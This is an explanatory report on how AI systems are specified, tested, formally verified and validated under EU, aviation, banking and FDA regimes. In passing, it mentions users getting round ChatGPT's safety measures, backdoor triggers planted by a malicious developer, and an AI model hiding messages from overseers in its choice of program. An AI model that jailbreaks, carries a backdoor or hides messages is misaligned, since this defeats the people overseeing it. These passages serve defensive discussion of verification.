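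One way to choose is to decide how many wasted interviews, *U*, are as bad as rejecting one suitable nurse. Version A's errors are then as bad as 16 + 36*U* wasted interviews, and version B's are as bad as 90 + 10*U*. The two are equal when *U* is 74/26, or about 2.8, so the hospital should prefer version B if rejecting a suitable nurse is three times as bad as wasting an interview, and version A if it is only twice as bad. A hospital that is closing wards for lack of staff and one with a single overworked recruiter could reasonably disagree about *U*, and they could not settle the disagreement by testing the software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using such a number is controversial in medicine, where it can mean weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of the health system.

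Combining metrics into one score hides this judgement without removing it. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of the shortlist that is suitable, and version A scores higher on it, by 0.71 to 0.64. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for suitable and unsuitable applicants, and version B scores higher on it, by 90% to 81%. A compliance manager who sees only one of these scores has no reason to suspect that the other ranks the versions in the opposite order. Reporting the component metrics separately, as the study favours, at least makes the disagreement visible.

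#### Test data and thresholds

The choice of test data can hide failures too. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps characteristics such as sex and age in the same proportions across different subsets of the data. Matching many characteristics in combination takes a very large dataset, so developers may match each proportion separately. The test set could then contain enough women and enough people over 55 but hardly any women over 55, and poor results for them would go unnoticed. A small test set also makes every measured rate less certain.

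Deciding what score is good enough often starts with comparing the software with people. It isn't obvious whether it should match the average dermatologist or the best one, and much depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups of high-risk patients, but might not need to do as well if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Similarly, the ranking software might be accurate enough for recruiters who read every application and only want a sensible order, but not for recruiters who stop at twenty.

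The Act requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics in the technical documentation and to report the expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups of people concerned. An authority could therefore ask the provider why it preferred accuracy to recall, and reject a poor answer. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues were unsure whether any were in development.

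### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out a complete self-assessment without waiting for the standards. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a detailed questionnaire about an AI system. The software they assessed recognises emotions in faces for an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's expression. They assessed two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

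Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the team rebuilt it and began by testing the copy. It picked the right one of four emotions 54% of the time, but its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it spread its confidence evenly over the four. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its confidence, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four options. The original documentation focused on accuracy and did not show this problem. The training images also came without information on age, sex or race, so the team could not assess fairness.

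The team then designed a larger model, added another collection of images and labelled the faces by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the target of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The model was right for 70% of female and 66% of male faces. By race, its accuracy ranged from about 70% for white people to 62% for African Americans. Autischer and colleagues considered these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

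For people aged 70 and over, however, accuracy was only 46%. The team did not fix this because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. That is reasonable for an art installation, but it shows how much passing an assessment depends on the intended use and on who decides which groups matter.

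The trial is good evidence that a structured assessment can make developers examine their own system more closely, but weaker evidence that the final system is reliable. The same people improved the model and judged the result. The before and after figures come from different collections of images, so part of the gain may be due to an easier test. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, the model is overconfident, with 79% confidence and 68% accuracy. The team counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, but higher confidence is an improvement only until it matches accuracy.

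As Autischer and colleagues note, this was not a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the team did not follow the Act's procedure. Until relevant standards or common specifications exist, a company selling such a biometric system under the high-risk rules would still need a notified body to assess it.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

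Someone must decide how many suitable nurses a system may reject, and whether it may reject more of the older ones. These decisions are partly about equal treatment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates such political decisions to standards bodies, although EU product law reserves them for the EU's political institutions.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, also objects to the make-up of those bodies. It presented the European Commission (2025) with its own count of JTC 21, in which over half of the 143 participants came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. According to Euronews (2025), it found that in national standards bodies, experts representing corporate interests made up 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

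The Commission cites a different figure, from a 2025 questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ partly because a self-employed consultant can be classed as a business interest in one and an independent in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the membership list does not give professional affiliations.

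The Commission also argues that the work needs people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't explain why the same people should decide which errors are tolerable. Consumer groups, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups have representatives in JTC 21, and the EU helps pay for their work on standards. The European consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' confederation ETUC receives about €366,000. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. Still, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such groups to take part.

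Its strongest reply is that the Commission must review a standard before it gains legal effect. The Commission checks whether the standard offers the level of protection the law requires, but says it has no power to intervene further in the technical content. This division of labour works well enough for lifts, but a legal requirement of "appropriate" accuracy gives the reviewers little to compare the standard with.

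The committees may decide less than their critics fear. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, and that a CE mark will not guarantee an unbiased system. If so, the difficult choices will pass to providers, who are even less accountable to the public than a committee. A standard that set a minimum recall or a maximum gap between groups would constrain providers more, but it would also make the committee's composition much more important. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a separate benchmarking institute for questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. The Commission could also set the most consequential limits itself in common specifications, and answer for them politically.

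#### The Ombudsman's decision

People affected by a standard also need to be able to read it. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned a Commission refusal to disclose harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure despite the copyright in the standards (Euronews, 2024). In a later case, the European Commission (2025) offered access to a standard through a login but maintained the copyright limits on copying and sharing it.

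The Commission argues that the ruling applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal, because drafts have no legal effect. It says it must keep JTC 21's preparatory documents confidential because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. A rejected nurse could therefore read the final standard but not find out who argued for it or which alternatives the committee turned down.

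Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the European Commission to adopt rules on transparency and balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI providers, and with them much of the expertise. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not yet ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

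Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their standards was meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get those bodies to be more open about their procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

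The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow them, and the Commission had told her that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for their own rules of procedure. Her finding on the review also rests on limited experience, because the Commission had so far cited only one of the standards it had requested for the AI Act. That standard covers quality management, where questions of rights are least acute.

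## How can a system be verified against a specification?

Once someone has set a figure, an engineer can check whether the system meets it. If the specification requires the ranking software to misread fewer than 1 in 1,000 CVs, for example, the engineer can run it on a sample of CVs and count the errors. Other requirements allow no exceptions, such as that a date of birth must never affect a score. For these, the engineer may be able to prove that the software complies on every possible input. Sampling works on a system of any size, but the result depends heavily on the sample. A proof covers every input in a defined set, though researchers can so far prove only narrow properties of fairly small networks.

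### What a clean test run supports

Suppose the engineer tests *n* CVs and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 clean tests (2,995 by the exact formula), and a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the engineer needs about 4,700 tests to support the 1 in 1,000 rate.

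The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most 5% of such runs would show no failures. It isn't the probability that this particular software is good enough, which also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the sample resembles the CVs the hospital will receive, that the software stays the same, and that the engineer can recognise a misread CV. Each attempt also needs fresh CVs, because an engineer who corrects every error and reruns the same 3,000 files until they pass learns almost nothing about the failure rate.

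Dependent tests reduce the effective sample size. If the 3,000 CVs come from only 30 templates, and all CVs from the same template pass or fail together, the engineer has effectively run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%.

An unrepresentative sample can be worse, because the results don't reveal the problem. If a tenth of the hospital's applicants send scanned paper CVs and the software misreads one scan in twenty, the true failure rate at the hospital is 1 in 200, five times the supposed limit. All 3,000 tests can still pass if the sample contains only digital files. NIST adds that the number of situations worth testing grows much faster than any organisation's budget.

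Random samples also give little information about inputs that people choose to make a system fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a flaw that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing what triggers it. Stress tests search for rare failures directly, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate.

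A failure-free record can make a system seem more reliable than the evidence supports. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that after a million miles without a failure, an automated vehicle's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But the upper limit at 95% confidence is three per million miles, and they note that this limit may stop holding if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

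Redundancy can reduce the number of tests needed to verify a very low failure rate. If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the system fails only when both do, the combined rate is one in a million. The engineer can check each component with about 3,000 tests instead of running three million on the whole system. This works only if the components fail independently, and two text extractors trained on the same CVs would probably fail on the same bad scan.

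### Proving a property for every input

A neural network receives each input as a list of numbers. The network is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives every input within distance ε of *x* the same classification as *x*. Researchers usually measure the distance as the largest change in any single number. For a photograph, an ε of 1/255 lets each colour value move one step up or down on the usual scale. Nobody could test every image within that distance, even for a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels. Such an image has 3,072 colour values, so the number of images to test can have more than 1,400 digits.

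Local robustness means that a network's output is stable around a given input, even if that output is wrong. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is locally robust at that image if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image.

The simplest way to prove such a property is interval bound propagation. Instead of feeding in one value for each input, the engineer feeds in a lowest and a highest value and works out the range of results at every step. Take a small network with two inputs, *x*₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and this score:

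ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) − 0.2

ReLU, a function commonly used in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network puts an input in one class if its score is positive and in another if the score is negative.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *x*₂ − *x*₁ | −0.7 | −0.3 |
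| ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.5 |

*x*₁ − *x*₂ is lowest when *x*₁ is at its lowest and *x*₂ is at its highest. The score is at least 0.1, which proves that it is positive for every combination of inputs in the two ranges. The network is therefore locally robust at (1.0, 0.5) with an ε of 0.1.

Interval propagation can fail to prove something true because it treats related quantities as independent. For example, if the score is instead 0.3 − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, each ReLU term can reach 0.2. The method therefore gives a lowest score of −0.1 and can't show that the score is always positive. But at least one of the terms is always zero, so the true lowest score is 0.1.

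Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. When *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and the score is at least 0.1. When *x*₂ is larger, the first term is zero and the score is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover every input, so the score is always positive.

Each split can double the number of cases, so 40 unsettled ReLU units could produce about a trillion cases. In practice, a verification tool drops each case as soon as the bounds settle it and splits only the rest. The best tools also bound each unit with linear formulas in the inputs instead of two fixed numbers, which preserves some of the relationships that intervals lose. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

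### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, presented in Lisbon in July. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

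Its results varied widely between sets of tasks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predictors of aircraft component life | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
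| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A tool can settle a task by showing that the network violates the property. The winner proved no properties of the traffic-sign networks, although two of the three classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. Sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the main track, and without them the winner's share falls to about 91%. The competing teams voted on which sets to include, so neither figure estimates the share of industrial networks that such tools could verify.

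How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on its architecture, how developers trained it and how large a range of inputs the property covers, as well as on its size. The winner settled every task for a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 unresolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. In some of the tasks for the largest network, only one pixel could change.

#### Can the proofs be wrong?

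Verification tools have bugs and can give wrong answers. The competition organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, compared with 123 for the winner. That may be a real advance, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. The designers of this set had already removed most images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers in other sets. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

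Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step, so a proof that ignores rounding can be unreliable close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of a borderline counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network. Hatfield-Dodds goes further in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, concluding that proofs which ignore rounding are irrelevant. That is too strong for a small network with a comfortable margin, such as the 0.1 in the worked example, and at least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

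#### Large models

In 2025 NIST judged that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, and this still holds. Today's language models are transformers, and the designers of the competition's vision transformers deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for these methods.

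A common workaround is to verify only a small part of the system, as with the sentence classifiers. These are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a separate, small network with 128 hidden units uses them to classify the sentence. The tools verify only the small network. If the language model converts an unusual phrasing into numbers outside the verified range, the proof doesn't cover it.

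For larger networks, NNV and n2v, two related tools from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. That guarantee relies on a sample, so the user again has to consider whether the sample was representative.

### How aviation uses this evidence

Engineers trace each requirement for conventional aircraft software to the lines of code that implement it. A trained network has no line of code for "turn left if the other aircraft is closing from the right", so regulators need another kind of evidence.

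Europe's main guidance on machine learning in aviation is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA recommends a "W-shaped" development process, in which engineers verify the model after training and again after adapting it to the aircraft's hardware. The second check matters partly because the adaptation can change how the computer rounds numbers.

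A research project for EASA (2024) examined whether data are representative, whether a model will generalise beyond them, and whether it is robust. Its findings went into the concept paper and are meant to support formal rules. Sampling is the natural source of evidence on generalisation if the data are representative, while proofs can provide evidence on robustness.

Such a proof might help with aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small neural networks that take five numbers describing two aircraft's positions and movements and advise which way to turn. Researchers wrote ten properties that the advice should have. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each, and the winner settled several in about two seconds.

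Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed the networks that predict component life. The properties to be verified include robustness, an expected range of outputs for given inputs, and a requirement that the prediction move in the right direction when sensor readings shift. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks, finding 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each counterexample gives the manufacturer a specific fault to investigate before seeking approval. The proofs cover only what a network does with the numbers it receives. Showing that the sensors are accurate and that a pilot follows the advice in time requires separate evidence.

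The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of the year. The draft went out for comment that August (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. At the end of July 2026, EUROCAE still listed it as a draft.

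EUROCAE describes ED-324 as a process standard, so it is unlikely to specify how robust a particular network must be. The committee also plans a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a target date of June 2027.

### From outputs to outcomes: "guaranteed safe AI"

The proofs described so far concern a network's output. People usually care more about what happens as a result, such as whether two aircraft collide. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending formal guarantees to those outcomes. Their approach, which they call "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit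 on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, an AI system might propose a plan for switching power lines on an electricity grid. The verifier would check that no line could overload under any level of demand the world model allows, and operators would carry out the plan only if it passed.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *q* at each step, a proof covering *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Someone has to estimate *q*, usually by comparing the model with observations, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample of observations.

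#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers behind NASA's Perseverance rover used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they had no such guarantee for the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

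Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by arguing that an imprecise model can still be safe to rely on if it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. Instead of simulating a body, scientists could check whether any of the virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the DNA if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies. The reply is convincing about precision, but it assumes that scientists know every way a virus could enter a cell. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is anywhere near knowing this, and would rather researchers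 spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, an accurate model of the world must be possible. But they need a model that people can audit and use in a proof, and the argument doesn't show that one is possible. The system's knowledge might be spread across billions of parameters in a form that allows neither.

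A better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then monitor whether reality matches the model and switch to a simpler backup system when it doesn't. In some designs, they need only prove that, for the next few steps, the backup could still recover control, which is much easier than proving that the main system is always safe.

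#### Can anyone specify harm?

Writing the specification is the harder problem for systems that deal with people. An engineer can write "a change of postcode never changes the score" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the software treats no nurse unfairly". Whether a low ranking harms someone depends on how far down the list recruiters read, why the ranking was low and what other jobs are available. A specification could include a substitute, such as a maximum difference in shortlisting rates between age groups, but people would still have to decide whether it is a good one.

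The two sides partly agree. The defenders concede that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain one of a wider set of methods. They still disagree, mainly about physical systems that people use or can interfere with, where a proof is most valuable but a reliable model is hardest to build.

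One of the proposal's main funders, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also changed course. It set up its Safeguarded AI programme to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that there was less need to develop specialised ones. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised statement of the programme's aims, she wrote that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for verifying what AI systems produce, starting with cybersecurity.

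### Why a proof written by AI doesn't verify the AI

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs and computer programs that another program checks. The checker relies on a small core of trusted code, often called a kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If the kernel is sound, a theorem whose proof passes is true, even if an unreliable or malicious model wrote the proof.

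For the same reason, the check provides no guarantee about the model. Suppose the ranking company asks an AI model to write a function that removes dates of birth from CVs, along with a proof that it always does so. The proof covers that function, but not the next function the model writes, the advice it gives to a recruiter, or what it would do with access to the company's email. Verifying the model itself would require a specification of its behaviour and a proof about its billions of parameters, which current methods can't provide.

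Even the verified function may not do what the company wants. If the specification covers dates of birth but not graduation years, the software can still infer an applicant's age, and the proof will still be valid. As AI systems do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

If thousands of programs meet a specification, a model could also hide a message in its choice of one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests asking for a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The model could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few ordinary programming tasks have just one solution, so it is more practical to limit the number of possible solutions than to require a single one.

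Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the verification competition, was written largely by AI. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 tasks in the main track without a penalty. Those tasks were not a random sample, and the organisers could not have detected every mistake, so the 3/*n* rule cannot be used to put its error rate below about 0.1%. A user who needs to rely on one of its proofs would therefore want a certificate that an independent program can check.

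## How do regulators judge whether a system suits its intended use?

Software that ranks job applications can meet its specification by processing a thousand of them in ten minutes and still be of little use to a hospital that needs dialysis nurses. Validation is meant to catch such failures, but regulators seldom do it themselves. In American banking and medicine, the bank or manufacturer collects the evidence, and regulators judge its quality. Their guidance on AI is non-binding, and much of it is still in draft.

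### Why a system can meet its specification and still fail

The simplest reason a system doesn't suit its intended use is that nobody wrote down a need, such as experience of dialysis. Verification can't reveal the omission, so somebody has to ask the nurses who will run the dialysis unit.

The applicants may also differ from those in the company's tests. Version B of the ranking software, in the earlier comparison of metrics, shortlisted 90% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. If *p* is the share of applicants who are suitable, the suitable share of the shortlist is:

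0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

In the company's test, one applicant in ten was suitable, and so was half the shortlist. At a hospital where only one applicant in fifty is suitable, about 16% of the shortlist would be, and recruiters would interview 116 people out of 1,000 to find 18 suitable ones. Even with the same error rates, the software is much less useful to the hospital. Those rates may also change, for instance if many applicants trained abroad and describe their qualifications in unfamiliar terms.

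A test can measure the wrong thing even with the right applicants. The company counts how many of the top twenty pass their interviews, but the hospital wants nurses who look after patients well and stay at least a year. If interviewers favour confident talkers, software trained on their decisions will too, and it will score well because the same preference affects who passes the interviews.

### How American banks validate their models

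Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much money to hold against losses and which payments look fraudulent. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators issued new guidance on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the standard text since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

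The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Validation here means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits are. This is broader than the engineering sense because it includes some verification. Validation has three components, which a model that estimates the chance of a personal loan defaulting can illustrate.

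#### Conceptual soundness

Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, along with the developers' own tests. They might notice that all the training data come from years of low interest rates, when few borrowers defaulted. For some models a theoretical review is impractical, so the Federal Reserve suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models instead.

#### Outcomes analysis

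The bank then compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default, which implies 200 defaults, but 260 occur. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an excess of 60, which is more than four standard deviations.

Borrowers' defaults are not independent, so the closure of one large factory could explain the whole excess even if the model is well built. The model may also still rank borrowers correctly, which is enough for choosing between applicants but not for setting interest rates. The bank sets its own thresholds for when a deviation calls for recalibration or a new model.

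This analysis can miss wrongful rejections, because the bank sees repayments only from the people it lent to. If the model wrongly turns down a whole group of reliable borrowers, the bank will have no repayment records from them to show the mistake. The hospital has the same problem with nurses it never interviewed.

#### Ongoing monitoring

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs a model urgently, before validating it, the regulators consider it sound practice to tell users about its limits and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The bank keeps checking a model after approval because it can deteriorate when products, customers or markets change. The bank may then adjust the model's output by hand (an "overlay"), recalibrate the model or rebuild it.

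#### Effective challenge

People who built a model are poorly placed to find its faults, so the guidance says objective experts should subject it to "effective challenge" from development onwards. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

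The AI Act's internal control procedure requires no such independence. But the bank still chooses its own validators. The Federal Reserve also gives banks some freedom over where validators sit in the organisation and whom they report to, because it considers the rigour of the review more important.

#### Bought-in and misused models

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data. Bank regulators still want the bank to learn as much as it can about how the model works and to compare the model's results with real outcomes. This would also be good advice for a hospital that uses a model to hire nurses, since it can record whom it hired and how they performed.

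The guidance also covers sound models used for the wrong purpose. A model that accurately predicts defaults on personal loans can be high risk if it is used for small-business lending. Before extending a model to a new use, a bank should consider further analysis of that use and review its controls. Banks should also assess their models together, because models that rely on the same house-price forecast can all go wrong at once.

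#### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidance?

The regulators wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In effect, a supervisor has to show that the bank's conduct is dangerous, and a missing validation report is evidence of that but not enough by itself.

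### The gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI models, except for generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. Regulators excluded both because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The document therefore gives banks detailed advice on validating a credit score but none on validating an agent that moves customers' money.

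Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that these systems are not exempt from supervision, because a bank's general risk management must still cover them. An article in American Banker argues that regulators have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves. Both are right, because general duties require a bank to control an agent but don't specify what evidence would show that it has.

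The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) groups sixteen components under six headings, from a system's permitted purpose to the evidence that its controls work. Examiners may consider the consequences of a failure, how much authority a bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than its technical sophistication. By that reasoning, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Under SR 26-2, the simple agent's fixed rules would not count as a model.

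The framework's approach to validation borrows from the older one. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to systems that change quickly, give varying answers or depend on outside suppliers. Each of these traits makes outcomes analysis harder. One correct response is weak evidence if an agent can respond differently to the same request, and once a supplier updates its model, earlier results describe a version the bank no longer uses.

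Morrison Foerster adds that the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks. It helps them see what an OCC examiner may ask, but it isn't joint guidance like SR 26-2. In April the three regulators were also planning to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out a more detailed procedure for deciding whether to trust a model. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) concerns AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. Software that reads scans is a medical device and has separate guidance. The FDA calls the aim "credibility", meaning trust in a model's performance in a particular context of use, backed by evidence. The steps are:

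1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including the model's role and any other evidence that people will use alongside it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

Model risk combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs.

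Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the consequences are also serious. Together, these make the model risk high.

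A camera system with AI checks that each vial of Drug B holds the right volume. An incorrect volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequences are again serious. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the model risk to medium.

The measuring of samples does nothing to improve the model. It changes how much depends on it.

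The plan in step 4 should become more demanding as the risk rises. Test data should be independent of the development data, for example by coming from another clinical trial or health system. Developers should report confidence intervals and explain why their metrics suit the use. If a person will work with the model, the evaluation should test them together, because a doctor, for example, may overrule good advice or accept bad advice.

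If a model falls short at step 7, the company can still add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, collect more data, test more rigorously, introduce controls or try a different kind of model. It can also narrow or abandon the context of use.

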